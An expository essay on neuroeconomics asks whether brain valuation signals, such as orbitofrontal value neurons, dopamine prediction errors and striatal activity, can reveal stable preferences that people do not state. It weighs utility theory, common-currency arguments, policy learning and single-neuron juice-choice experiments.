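# Can the brain's valuation systems reveal stable preferences that people do not report?

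## What the question asks, and the background it needs

Neuroeconomics is the study of how brains value options and choose among them. Neuroeconomists have found a few brain areas where activity rises and falls with how much an animal or a person values an option. Some writers conclude that the brain holds something close to a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the outcomes an agent prefers. They think reading that function would show what people prefer better than asking them does.

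Suppose a shopper tells an interviewer that she prefers fruit to crisps, then buys crisps ten minutes later. The next day she looks at pictures of both in a brain scanner. If the brain area that usually tracks value responds more strongly to the crisps, perhaps she gave the interviewer a polite answer and the scan shows what she really likes. If it responds more strongly to the fruit, perhaps she wanted fruit all along and bought crisps out of habit, or perhaps the scanner picked up something other than preference. The scan adds a third measurement to two that already disagree, so we need a reason to trust it over the others.

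Economists know that answers to hypothetical questions usually overstate what people would pay and lean toward options that look virtuous, as *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim and colleagues, 2013) notes. The problem is worst for goods that have no market, such as an unspoiled coastline, because economists have little else to go on. The paper therefore proposes finding reactions, including brain activity, that reliably accompany real choices, and using them to infer preferences where no choices exist. Philosophers of desire are interested because they disagree about whether a preference is a real inner state or a convenient summary of what somebody does. Writers on AI are interested because they want a machine to learn what people value. *The Neuroscience of Desire* (Muehlhauser, 2011) surveys the field partly for that reason, and the idea that people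 have a utility function they are unaware of belongs to the same line of thought.

### Preferences and their consistency

A stated preference is what a person says they prefer or would pay when the answer has no real consequences. A revealed preference is the ordering of options that an observer infers from choices that do have real consequences. To make that inference, the observer also needs information or assumptions about what the person believes. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, give the example of a man who leaves his office for a Starbucks because he prefers to drink coffee and believes that the café has some and the office has none. Similarly, if a shopper buys crisps believing that every apple in the shop is bruised, her purchase shows very little about how she ranks fruit and crisps.

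Suppose biscuits are also available, and she picks crisps over biscuits and biscuits over an apple. Transitivity requires her to prefer crisps to the apple. If she picks the apple instead, no utility function fits her choices, because crisps would need a higher number than biscuits, biscuits a higher number than the apple, and the apple a higher number than crisps.

A stable preference requires more than the absence of such circles. The ordering must also stay the same across repetitions, wordings, methods of measurement and time, apart from random noise. Someone who picks crisps over biscuits in eighty trials out of a hundred may well have a stable preference. A person doesn't have one if they rank the three snacks without a circle on Monday but reverse the order on Tuesday because the question was worded differently. If people construct a preference when asked for it, there may be no stored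 ordering for a scanner to find.

### From choices to numbers

The best-known bridge from preferences to numbers is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns gambles, that is, lists of outcomes with a probability for each, and it places four conditions on a person's preferences among them. Demski, in a short reference entry on the theorem, states them much as follows:

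- Completeness: of any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: her preferences among gambles do not run in circles.
- Continuity: if she ranks crisps above biscuits and biscuits above an apple, there is some probability of crisps (with an apple otherwise) that she finds exactly as good as biscuits for certain.
- Independence: if she prefers crisps to an apple, she also prefers a coin flip between crisps and biscuits to a coin flip between an apple and biscuits. Mixing the same third thing into both sides in the same proportion cannot turn her preference round.

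Whoever meets all four conditions ranks gambles by expected utility. There is a function u such that she prefers whichever gamble has the higher value of

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where the x's are the outcomes and the p's their probabilities. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote out the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

The continuity condition also gives us a way to measure u. We can assign crisps 1 and the apple 0, then vary the chance of crisps in a gamble between the two until the shopper is indifferent between the gamble and the biscuits. If that happens at a 70% chance of crisps, biscuits get 0.7. The choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary. Values of 30 for crisps, 24 for biscuits and 10 for the apple predict the same choices, because 24 is 70% of the way from 10 to 30. Biscuits are worth 70% as much as crisps on the first scale and 80%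 on the second, so the ratio of two values has no meaning. Her choices do determine the relative sizes of the gaps between values. Without gambles, they determine only the order.

The theorem applies only to people who meet the four conditions. It does not show that anyone does, and from the 1950s on economists found patterns of human choice that violate them. It also requires nothing of the brain, so a person could meet all four conditions without any quantity in her head that corresponds to u.

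### As if, or because

Economists long saw it as a strength that their theory did not describe how people actually decide. In 1953, Milton Friedman gave the example of an expert billiards player. An observer can predict his shots very well by assuming that he knows the geometry and solves the equations for each angle. The player does no such calculations, but he would not be an expert if his shots differed much from the calculated ones. Friedman held that firms likewise act as if they calculated how to maximise their returns, and economists extend the point to consumers and utility. The review *The description–experience gap* (2021) treats this as a form of instrumentalism, the view that a theory's predictions matter more than the realism of its assumptions.

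An experiment on worms shows how little an animal needs in order to choose "as if" it were maximizing a utility function. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) offered single worms two kinds of bacteria, one better for growth than the other, at many different relative abundances, and recorded electrically how much of each the worm ate. They then applied the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, a test that choices pass if and only if some utility function could have produced them. The worms, which have 302 neurons each, passed. Much of their behaviour is steering, in which a worm swings its head from side to side and bends further toward the side where an attractive chemical is getting stronger. Katzen and colleagues suspect that some of the worm's sensory neurons help to assign value, but they say that passing the test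 does not show that the worm reasons.

Neuroeconomists make the bolder claim that consistent choosers behave as they do because their brains represent the value of each option in the firing rates of neurons. Wu and Glimcher (2018), in *The Emerging Standard Neurobiological Model of Decision Making*, describe this claim as a literal reading of the old theory. One network of brain areas learns and stores the values. Another compares them through competition between groups of neurons, in which the most active group suppresses the rest and determines the action.

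Wu and Glimcher distinguish firing rates from utility in two ways. First, a firing rate is a physical quantity with a true zero and a maximum of about a thousand impulses a second, whereas utility has no natural zero or unit. They therefore call the neural quantity subjective value, and look for activity that rises linearly with the utilities they estimate from choices. Second, and more important here, subjective values cause choices, so Wu and Glimcher expect the two to agree, apart from noise, even when the choices violate utility theory. In that case, if the shopper's choices among her three snacks form a cycle, her neural activity will too. The "because" claim would then be true of her, but she would still have no utility function and no stable preference to detect.

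Neural value can reveal something that choices hide only if the two sometimes differ. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) reports such differences in decisions between offers that arrive one after the other. The chosen offer was sometimes not the one with the highest neural value, and some influences affected the choice only after the values had been compared. These cases are promising for finding preferences behind mistaken choices, though they involve small errors and biases in a laboratory task.

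Piantadosi and Hayden (2015), in *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models*, point out that choices alone cannot settle whether a value stage exists. In a commentary on their paper, Padoa-Schioppa (2015) argues for one based on two findings together, that neurons in certain frontal areas track subjective value and that damage to those areas disrupts economic decisions.

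### The areas in question

The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) is the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes. When monkeys choose between juices, many OFC neurons fire faster for more appealing offers, and researchers at Washington University in St. Louis changed the monkeys' choices by changing these neurons' activity. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobe, overlaps the OFC and is the area most often linked to value in human brain scans.

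Many authors treat the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) as one area. Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions*, warns against this, because the vmPFC and the core of the OFC belong to different networks with few connections between them. The most precise evidence therefore comes from the OFC in monkeys, while the most plentiful human evidence comes from the vmPFC, which may not do the same job. Researchers were still investigating how the two areas divide the work when *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* appeared in 2026.

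Deeper in the brain lies the ventral striatum, which receives direct connections from dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Popular accounts present dopamine as a pleasure or value signal, but the standard theory is that these neurons report surprise about reward. In the usual model, V(t) is the brain's estimate at moment t of the reward still to come, r(t) is the reward that arrives, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. The prediction error is

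δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t),

and after each experience the estimate V(t) moves by some fraction of δ(t). Suppose an animal expects 0.6 units of juice, gets 1, and expects nothing afterwards. The error is 0.4, and if the fraction is one half the next estimate is 0.8. After many rounds the estimate approaches 1 and the error at the moment of delivery vanishes. If a tone always comes before the juice, the burst of firing moves to the tone, and if the juice then fails to arrive, firing drops below its resting rate. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded this pattern in 1997. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, describes the error as a global signal from the dopamine neurons to the striatum and the frontal cortex.

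A mediocre snack that nobody expected should therefore produce a clear burst, even though a favourite snack that arrives exactly when expected should produce none. Activity in the ventral striatum also follows prediction errors, so the same caution applies to using it as a measure of how much a person prefers something.

### What each method can measure

Researchers can time each impulse a single neuron fires by placing a fine electrode next to it. Of the methods described here, this one comes closest to measuring the quantity in Wu and Glimcher's theory, but the electrode has to go into the brain, so most of the evidence is from animals.

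Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen from outside the skull. Active neurons draw in fresh blood, and the signal peaks about four to five seconds later, according to a 2013 review, *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*. Researchers usually measure blocks of tissue several millimetres across, so each measurement combines signals from neighbouring cells with different functions. There is also some dispute about the link between blood oxygen and neural activity. In a study by Samira Epp and colleagues, publicised by the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2025), the blood-oxygen signal sometimes moved in the opposite direction to the tissue's use of oxygen. Critics reply that most of this mismatch reflects uncertainty in the estimates of oxygen use.

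Recording and scanning both yield correlations. An area's activity could track value because the area receives a copy of a decision made elsewhere in the brain. Lesion studies can provide evidence about causes: if people with damage to an area can no longer choose consistently, the area was probably necessary for doing so. However, researchers don't choose where the damage occurs, and it rarely follows anatomical borders. In animals, experimenters can choose the place and time of electrical stimulation. In healthy people, they can apply magnetic pulses or weak currents through the scalp, but *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (2018) cautions that these spread and reach only some regions.

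A causal result may also apply only to the task that was tested. In a study of motion vision, *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* (2004), researchers stimulated only sites that were strongly selective for one direction of movement. The effect on the animals' judgements still varied with how the neurons at each site responded to visual depth, which was irrelevant to the task. An area that drives choices between juices may thus contribute differently when the task changes.

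### Three meanings of "ground"

People who say that brain activity grounds our preferences may have any of three claims in mind.

The evidential claim is that brain activity indicates what a person prefers. Correlation is enough to support this claim, even if the activity does not cause the choice. But the correlation must hold for new people and new goods, and the scan must add information beyond what the person would say if asked.

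The constitutive claim is that a preference consists in the brain activity. Good prediction cannot establish this, because the activity could be evidence of a preference without being the preference. Dietrich and List give an example from archaeology, where broken pots are evidence of how an ancient people lived but do not make up their way of life. They take preferences to be real mental states, but deny that economists should explain behaviour by brain processes instead, because they regard the mind as a higher level of description than the brain. Establishing the constitutive claim requires causal evidence from lesions and stimulation. It also requires showing that the activity plays the whole role of a preference, in the shop as well as the laboratory, and arguing that whatever plays that role is the preference.

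The authority claim is that brain activity should decide which preferences others respect. Suppose the shopper asks a friend to bring her some fruit, but the friend has seen a brain scan suggesting that she prefers crisps. The scan may be an excellent guide to what she would eat with both in front of her, and it may even show what her preference consists in. The friend would still need a moral argument to decide whether to bring crisps to someone who has asked for fruit. Wu and Glimcher remark that the link between subjective value and inconsistent choice may have profound implications for welfare theory, the part of economics that judges how well off people are, but they do not say what those implications would be.

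## Theoretical arguments for and against a value scale in the brain

Neuroeconomists who say that people choose as they do because their brains represent values need those values to lie on a single scale. They call this scale a common currency, and in their view the brain uses it to compare different kinds of goods. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, say that such a scale would give each option a single number. That number would show how much the option is worth, not just where it ranks, and would not depend on what else is on offer. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, defends the idea and also requires the scale to show amounts. A brain that only ranked crisps above biscuits and biscuits above apples would therefore not have a common currency.

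### The case for one scale

The oldest argument for a common currency, which Sripada calls the "How else?" argument, is a challenge to name an alternative. People trade food against money, safety and leisure. Without a common scale, the brain would need a separate rule for each pair of goods. Twenty goods make 190 pairs, and every pair would need further rules for different amounts. With one scale, the brain needs only a way to value each of the twenty goods. If one food stops being nourishing, the brain has to change one valuation instead of nineteen rules.

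A single value scale also makes choices transitive, so someone who picks A over B and B over C will pick A over C. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011) explain why in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*. If each good's value depends on that good alone, the first two choices imply that A is worth more than B and B more than C, so A is worth more than C. Choices can form a cycle only if a good's value depends on the alternative, for example if crisps are worth more beside biscuits than beside an apple. But transitive choices don't prove that the brain assigns amounts of value, because a memorised ranking without amounts would also produce them. The better argument for amounts is that people trade off quantities. A ranking of ice-cream flavours doesn't determine whether someone will choose one scoop of chocolate or three of vanilla.

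Padoa-Schioppa (2011), in *Neurobiology of Economic Choice*, builds these ideas into what he calls the good-based model, which has three steps:

1. The brain computes a value for each good independently, combining everything that matters about it, such as flavour, amount, delay and the chance of getting it.
2. It compares the values and selects a good, regardless of where the goods are or what movement would obtain them.
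3. It plans the action that will obtain the selected good.

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai use the example of a customer who is indifferent between one scoop of chocolate and two of vanilla. If value grows in proportion to amount, a scoop of chocolate is worth 2 on a scale where a scoop of vanilla is worth 1. Offered one scoop of chocolate or three of vanilla, the customer's brain computes values of 2 and 3, selects the vanilla, and then plans to point at the vanilla tub on the left. If the tubs swap places, only the pointing changes. In this model, the brain computes values when the choice comes up rather than retrieving stored ones. A preference can still be stable, as long as the computation gives the same answer each time.

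Paul Glimcher, who calls the physical quantity in his theory "hard" utility, at first assigned it to actions rather than goods. As Petracca recounts, Glimcher treated a choice between a peach and a mango as a choice between grasping the peach and grasping the mango. The idea goes back to a 1999 study in which Platt and Glimcher let monkeys obtain juice by moving their eyes. Neurons in a parietal area involved in eye movements fired according to the size and probability of the reward. Glimcher has since accepted the core of the good-based model, though he suggests that a decision may start among goods and finish among actions. The difference matters for reading preferences from the brain because the value of grasping a mango includes the effort of reaching for it. Grasping a mango on a high shelf could therefore have a lower value than grasping a peach that the person likes less.

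A further argument comes from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent learns from reward by trial and error. The standard aim is to maximise the total

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward that arrives now, r₁ the next one, and so on, and γ discounts the future as before. Suppose a monkey can take a left path with water at once, or a right path with nothing at first and fruit one step later. If the water counts as 2, the fruit as 5 and γ is 0.9, the left path totals 2 and the right path 4.5. The monkey can add up a path that offers both water and fruit only if the two rewards come in the same unit.

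Hayden and Niv grant that such models presuppose a common unit of reward, but they deny that such rewards must be transitive or consistent from one occasion to the next, as an economist's values must. The argument also depends on assumptions about what the animal is trying to do. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that value in the classical sense exists only if, among other things, the agent discounts the future at a constant rate and is neutral about risk. Researchers have challenged these assumptions for living animals.

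### Choosing without an overall value

Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can compute values when it has to, but they doubt that it usually does. People can choose between an orange and a car without assigning a value to either, because a thirsty person needs the orange and a person with somewhere to go needs the car. Psychologists have also described several ways to make closer choices without giving any option an overall value.

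Under the priority heuristic, which Brandstätter and colleagues proposed in 2006, the chooser compares the options on one feature and moves on to the next only if the first doesn't decide the choice. The alternative is a value sum. *Separability*, a textbook chapter on value functions, gives the example of a flat whose overall value is the sum of separate values for its size, location and price. Suppose a shopper looking for a flat sees three in the same street. In her value sum, each flat gets one point per square metre and loses one point for every £10 of monthly rent.

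| Flat | Size | Rent | Value sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | £500 | 40 − 50 = −10 |
| B | 50 m² | £540 | 50 − 54 = −4 |
| C | 60 m² | £580 | 60 − 58 = 2 |

If she chooses by the value sum, she prefers C to B and B to A, and therefore C to A. If she instead uses the heuristic, she compares rent first and ignores any difference under £50. The rents of A and B differ by only £40, so she compares size and takes B. She takes C over B for the same reason. But the rents of A and C differ by £80, so she decides on rent alone and takes A. These three choices form a cycle, which no utility function can fit. Yet an observer who saw only the choices between A and B and between B and C could fit the value sum to them perfectly.

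Hayden and Niv report that the priority heuristic accounts for several cycles seen in real choices and for well-known violations of the independence condition. This makes the heuristic a serious rival to a value scale, at least for choices among gambles, where most of those findings come from.

Stewart and colleagues' decision by sampling, also published in 2006, uses ranks. The chooser compares each feature of an option with a few examples that come to mind and counts how many it beats. Suppose she recalls rents of £450, £550, £570 and £700, and sizes of 45, 48, 55 and 70 square metres. Flat B is cheaper than three of the rents and larger than two of the sizes, for a total of five wins. Flat C has one win on rent and three on size, for a total of four, so she prefers B. If she instead recalls rents of £400, £450, £600 and £700, and the same sizes, each flat gets two wins on rent, and C beats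 B by five to four. A researcher might find neurons that track these totals, but the totals depend on the remembered examples as much as on the flat, so measurements taken on different days need not match.

A system can also contain a signal that correlates with value even if no part of the system has calculated that value. Hayden and Niv give the example of a swarm of bees choosing a nest site. Sites differ on about twenty features, and each scout inaccurately checks three or four of them before signalling to the others how good the site seemed. Support for a site then attracts more support, until the swarm settles on one. A researcher who counted each site's supporters would probably find that the count rose with the site's quality, even though no bee had assessed any site as a whole.

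The order in which people gather information is consistent with both heuristics and a common currency. In laboratory studies where people can choose which facts to uncover, they tend to compare all the options on one attribute before going on to the next. This pattern fits the heuristics, since someone computing a total for each option might be expected to finish one option first. But Sripada notes that several successful models of choice combine the same pattern with a common currency. In these models, a buyer compares two cars on cost, then on safety, then on style, and adds up the advantages in a common unit. A better test is whether a large advantage on a later attribute can outweigh a modest disadvantage on the first. It can if the buyer adds up the advantages, but not if the buyer follows the priority heuristic and stops before reaching the later attribute.

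Sripada also suggests that the brain may use a currency to choose among methods of choosing. The flat-hunter's brain might find it worthwhile to compare only the rents, without ever valuing the flats. Measuring this currency would then show which method suits her, but not which flat she prefers.

### Learning what to do without learning what things are worth

Hayden and Niv propose that the brain often learns a policy directly, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Their main example is the actor-critic, a well-known learning method. The critic keeps one number for the whole situation, the reward the agent can expect given its current behavior. The actor keeps a weight for each action, and higher weights make actions more likely. The prediction error after each action is here the reward minus the critic's number. A positive error raises that action's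 weight, and a negative error lowers it.

Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An agent that chooses at random gets 2.25 drops on average. Once the critic has learned this average, the prediction errors are −1.25, −0.25, +0.75 and +0.75, so the agent starts to choose the first two actions less often and the last two more often. If it tries the third action more often than the fourth, the third gains more weight, and the agent then tries it even more often. Hayden and Niv explain that training can end with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. With different luck, the fourth action would have ended with the weight of 1, and either result gives the agent as much juice as possible.

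Nobody can recover the values from those weights. If we treated them as values, we would conclude that the fourth action was worth no more than the first, when it yields three times the reward. The weights are no better partway through training, when they might be 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2, because two actions with the same reward then have very different weights. The critic's number doesn't help either, since it ends up near 3 and applies to the situation as a whole. If our shopper learned to buy crisps this way, her brain might contain a strong tendency to reach for them but no record of how much better they are than biscuits.

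Defenders of the common currency reply that the agent could not have learned its policy without values. Fox and Loewenstein show why with REINFORCE, a simple method of policy learning, which changes the policy in proportion to

Σₜ Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ).

Here π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability of the action taken in the situation at time t, ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction of change that makes that action more likely, and Rₜ is the total discounted reward that followed, which is an estimate of the action's value. If the monkey at the fork used only the immediate reward, it would learn to go left for the water and never find out that the fruit was better. In many experiments each choice brings its reward immediately, so the immediate reward and the total are the same. Fox and Loewenstein suspect that this has misled people into thinking that policy learning needs no values.

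Sripada concludes that a policy learner uses a common currency while learning, though not necessarily when deciding. That seems right, but it doesn't help much with reading preferences. Fox and Loewenstein call these value estimates "volatile" because the agent discards them after each round of experience, so a scan at the moment of choice would come too late to find them. Sripada adds that a fully learned policy does indicate that its actions are the best available. In the juice example, we can infer only that no action beats the third, not that the fourth is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

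Some evidence suggests that animals learn policies directly. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023) found that direct policy learning explained mice's behavior better than value learning did as they learned a simple task. The evidence in people is more mixed. In *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain* (2017), brain scans of 39 volunteers fitted a model in which an actor-critic works alongside a separate process that learns the values of actions.

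### Policies or rescaled values?

Hayden and Niv base much of their case on two experiments with people. The first is reported in *Signals in Human Striatum Are Appropriate for Policy Update* (2011). Li and Daw scanned volunteers who chose repeatedly between two options that paid off with different probabilities, and who saw after each choice what both options had paid. Someone who tracks the value of each option separately should raise both estimates when both options pay. Under policy learning, a person learns only which option to favour, so they should change nothing in that case because neither option did better. The volunteers' choices and the signals in their striatum suggested that they updated the two options in opposite directions, as policy learning predicts.

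However, a brain that learned how much better one option is than another would show the same pattern. *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* (2017) found that the striatal signal rose with the difference between the chosen and unchosen outcomes and fell with the difference the person expected, and interpreted this as learning about relative values.

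The second experiment, by Palminteri and colleagues in 2015, separates the possibilities better. Twenty-eight volunteers learned about pairs of symbols. In some pairs, one symbol won 50 cents 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time. In other pairs, the symbols lost 50 cents at those same rates. Afterwards the volunteers chose between symbols from different pairs. Where they had seen the outcomes of both symbols during learning, they favoured the symbol that lost 25% of the time over the one that won 25% of the time, although the first loses 12.5 cents on average and the second earns 12.5.

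Hayden and Niv take this as a sign of policy learning, since the milder loser was the better choice in its own pair and the weaker winner was the worse choice in its pair. But a pure policy learner should also have been indifferent between the better winner and the milder loser, because the volunteers had picked each about equally often, yet they preferred the better winner. Palminteri and colleagues therefore proposed that people do compute values, but measure each outcome against what they have learned to expect from the pair. On average, the winning pairs pay +25 cents and the losing pairs −25. Suppose a volunteer has learned about two-thirds of each average, and so expects +17 cents from a winning pair and −17 from a losing pair.

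| Symbol | Average payment | Expected from the pair | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better winner | +37.5 | +17 | +20.5 |
| Weaker winner | +12.5 | +17 | −4.5 |
| Milder loser | −12.5 | −17 | +4.5 |
| Worse loser | −37.5 | −17 | −20.5 |

The relative values reproduce both findings. The milder loser comes out ahead of the weaker winner, and the better winner stays on top.

Later work has tried to identify the rule people use to rescale rewards. In range normalisation, a person subtracts the lowest reward in the context from each reward, then divides by the gap between the highest and the lowest. In divisive normalisation, the person divides each reward by the sum of them all. Rewards of 10 and 20 become 0 and 1 under the range rule, and 1/3 and 2/3 under the divisive rule. Adding a third option worth 15 leaves the best option at 1 under the range rule but lowers it from 2/3 to 4/9 under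 the divisive rule. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (2023) varied the number of options and the spread of rewards, and its results ruled out the divisive rule and supported the range rule. Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, had already found that such rescaling helps people learn but leads to irrational preferences later.

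*The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative* (Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos, 2025) provides evidence that context distorts values themselves. In the study, 98 people learned the values of three options and reported them before making any choices between them. Their reports already showed effects of context, which a learned tendency to choose one option over another can't easily explain. Habit may still contribute to what people choose, judging by the title of *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (2025).

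Rescaled values are more useful than policy weights to an observer trying to infer values from brain activity. If the scale runs from 10 to 30 cents, a rescaled value of 0.5 means 20 cents, whereas weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 cannot be converted back into drops of juice. But the conversion works only if the observer already knows the ends of the scale. When the options are fruit and crisps, those ends are subjective values, which the observer is trying to find out.

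### Predictions that separate the theories

It should be possible to add values on a value scale. Hayden and Niv propose showing an animal two familiar offers of 0.1 ml of juice that it has never seen together. If neurons encode value, they should respond much as they do to a single offer of 0.2 ml, even though the animal has never learned what to do with the combination. Policy learning gives no reason to expect this response. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run the test when they wrote. A negative result would be hard to interpret if the neurons also adjust to the range of values on offer, so the experimenter would have to keep that range fixed.

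If the brain has a value scale, it should also represent values when there is nothing to choose. In *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026) used two monkeys' choices to find gambles that each animal liked equally. In a separate task with no choice, neurons in the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, responded equally to cues that the animal valued equally. This favours a value scale, since the animal doesn't need a policy for choosing between gambles when it sees only one.

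The good-based model, unlike the action-based model, predicts that the brain settles on a good before it settles on a movement. In *Sequential selection of economic good and action in medial frontal cortex*, Chen and Stuphorn (2015) recorded from a frontal area involved in eye movements while monkeys chose between gambles. The neurons signalled the chosen gamble about 100 milliseconds before the eye movement that would obtain it. Effort is a harder test because it seems to belong to the action. In *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs*, Cai and Padoa-Schioppa (2019) varied how far monkeys had to move their eyes and found that the animals still decided among goods. They acknowledge that experimenters can separate choice from action in this way but that everyday settings generally don't allow it.

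The ability to choose among new offers also seems to favour a value scale, because an agent with only a learned weight for each familiar action has no basis for choosing an unfamiliar one. But a system that learns by policy methods can develop values as it learns. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 simulated neural networks trained with an actor and a critic. All 20 came to compute the value of each offer before comparing the values, which let them handle offers they had not met in training. When the researchers removed the connections among a network's neurons, it could no longer choose, but it still carried information about value. The result shows that Hayden and Niv's learning method doesn't rule out a value scale. It is weaker evidence that brains have one, because the researchers had fixed the relative worth of the goods in advance and rewarded the networks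 accordingly.

Policy learning makes its most distinctive prediction about options that an animal has stopped choosing. Suppose an experimenter blocks the third of the four juice actions after an animal has settled on it. If the animal has stored the values 1, 2, 3 and 3, it should switch to the fourth action at once. If it has stored only the weights 0, 0, 1 and 0, it should choose at random among the other three until it relearns which one is best.

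## Recordings from single neurons in animals

Single-neuron recordings can test the good-based model fairly directly. If the brain computes a value for each good and then compares the values, the activity of some neurons should vary with what is on offer, and the activity of others with the outcome of the comparison. In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) looked for both kinds by recording from 931 OFC neurons while monkeys chose between juices.

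### An exchange rate between juices

In these experiments, a monkey sees two groups of coloured squares on a screen. The colour shows which juice is offered, and the number of squares shows how much. The monkey chooses a group with an eye movement and gets that juice. Given equal amounts, it may prefer grape juice to apple, but it will choose apple if offered enough of it. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a monkey that chooses grape half the time when offered one unit of grape juice or three of apple. The two offers are worth the same to the monkey. Researchers write this exchange rate as 1A = 3B, where A is the preferred juice.

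Choices are noisy, and none of the offers may fall exactly on the point of indifference, so researchers estimate the rate by fitting a curve. In *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, the probability that the monkey takes juice B is

Φ(a₀ + a₁ log(q_B/q_A)),

where q_A and q_B are the amounts on offer. The function Φ, the cumulative normal curve, turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into 50%. The monkey is therefore indifferent when the expression in brackets is 0. That happens when q_B/q_A = exp(−a₀/a₁), and this ratio is the exchange rate. The number a₁ measures how sharply the monkey's choices switch around that point. If the exchange rate is 3 and a₁ is also 3, the monkey should take B on 11% of trials when there is twice as much B as A, on 50% when there is three times as much, and on 98% when there is six times as much. A smaller a₁ would mean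 more mistakes at the same exchange rate, so the method keeps noise apart from preference. In one session of the 2006 study, the exchange rate came out at 4.1.

Once researchers know the rate, they can express every offer in drops of B and look for neurons that follow the result. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three kinds:

- Offer value cells track the value of one particular juice, whichever juice the monkey then takes.
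- Chosen value cells track the value of what the monkey takes, whichever juice it is.
- Chosen juice cells have one firing rate when the monkey takes A and another when it takes B, whatever the amounts.

For a monkey with an exchange rate of 3, the cells would track these quantities:

| Offers | Monkey takes | Offer value A | Offer value B | Chosen value | Chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
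| 1A or 2B | A | 3 | 2 | 3 | A |
| 1A or 6B | B | 3 | 6 | 6 | B |
| 2A or 6B | A | 6 | 6 | 6 | A |
| 2A or 6B | B | 6 | 6 | 6 | B |

The chosen value cells are the best evidence here for a common currency. They fire at about the same rate whether the monkey takes two units of grape juice or six of apple, so neither the taste nor the amount of liquid can explain their firing. In one of these cells, chosen value accounted for 86% of the variation in firing. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that these three quantities explained the activity of the whole population significantly better than the alternatives, which included the difference between the two values and their total. The cells' firing also did not depend on which side of the screen a juice was on.

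Offer value cells are harder to interpret. Each cell's firing varies almost linearly with the amount of one juice, so within one session a cell that measured only the amount of that juice would look the same. A later experiment makes that interpretation less likely. In *Neuronal Activity in Orbitofrontal Cortex during Trinary Choices under Risk*, Barretto-Garcia and colleagues let monkeys choose among three juices that varied in amount and in the probability of delivery. The activity of offer value cells reflected the animals' attitude to risk and varied from session to session with their choices, which would not happen if the cells measured only the amount of juice.

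The same approach works for some goods other than juice. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe an experiment by Watson and Platt in which male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters. OFC neurons tracked the value implied by this trade-off. In other recordings, some neurons combined the amount of juice with the delay before it arrived or the effort of getting it.

### Changing the alternative

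A cell that seems to track the value of apple juice might instead track how apple juice compares with the other juice on offer. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, tested this by adding a third juice. On each trial, monkeys chose between A and B, B and C, or A and C, with the pairs in mixed order. The experiment covered 557 neurons over 124 sessions (Padoa-Schioppa, 2010). Cells that tracked the value of B usually fired at the same rate whether the alternative was A or C.

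Padoa-Schioppa and Assad call this property menu invariance. It would explain why the monkeys' choices were transitive. It also implies that exchange rates multiply, so if 1A = 3B and 1B = 2C, then 1A should equal 6C. Barretto-Garcia and colleagues found that the neurons also represented value in the same way whether the monkey had two offers or three.

An older experiment seems to contradict this. In 1999, Tremblay and Schultz recorded from OFC neurons in monkeys that had learned which pictures predicted a raisin, a piece of apple or some cereal. In separate choice tests, the monkeys preferred raisins to apple and apple to cereal on at least 90% of trials. They made no choices during the recordings, and each block of trials included only two of the three foods. Of 65 neurons that distinguished between foods, 40 responded to a food differently depending on which other food was in the block.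 One neuron fired while the monkey waited for apple if the other food was cereal, but not if it was raisins. Cromwell, Hassani and Schultz, in *Relative reward processing in primate striatum*, later found similar shifts in nearly half the striatal neurons they studied.

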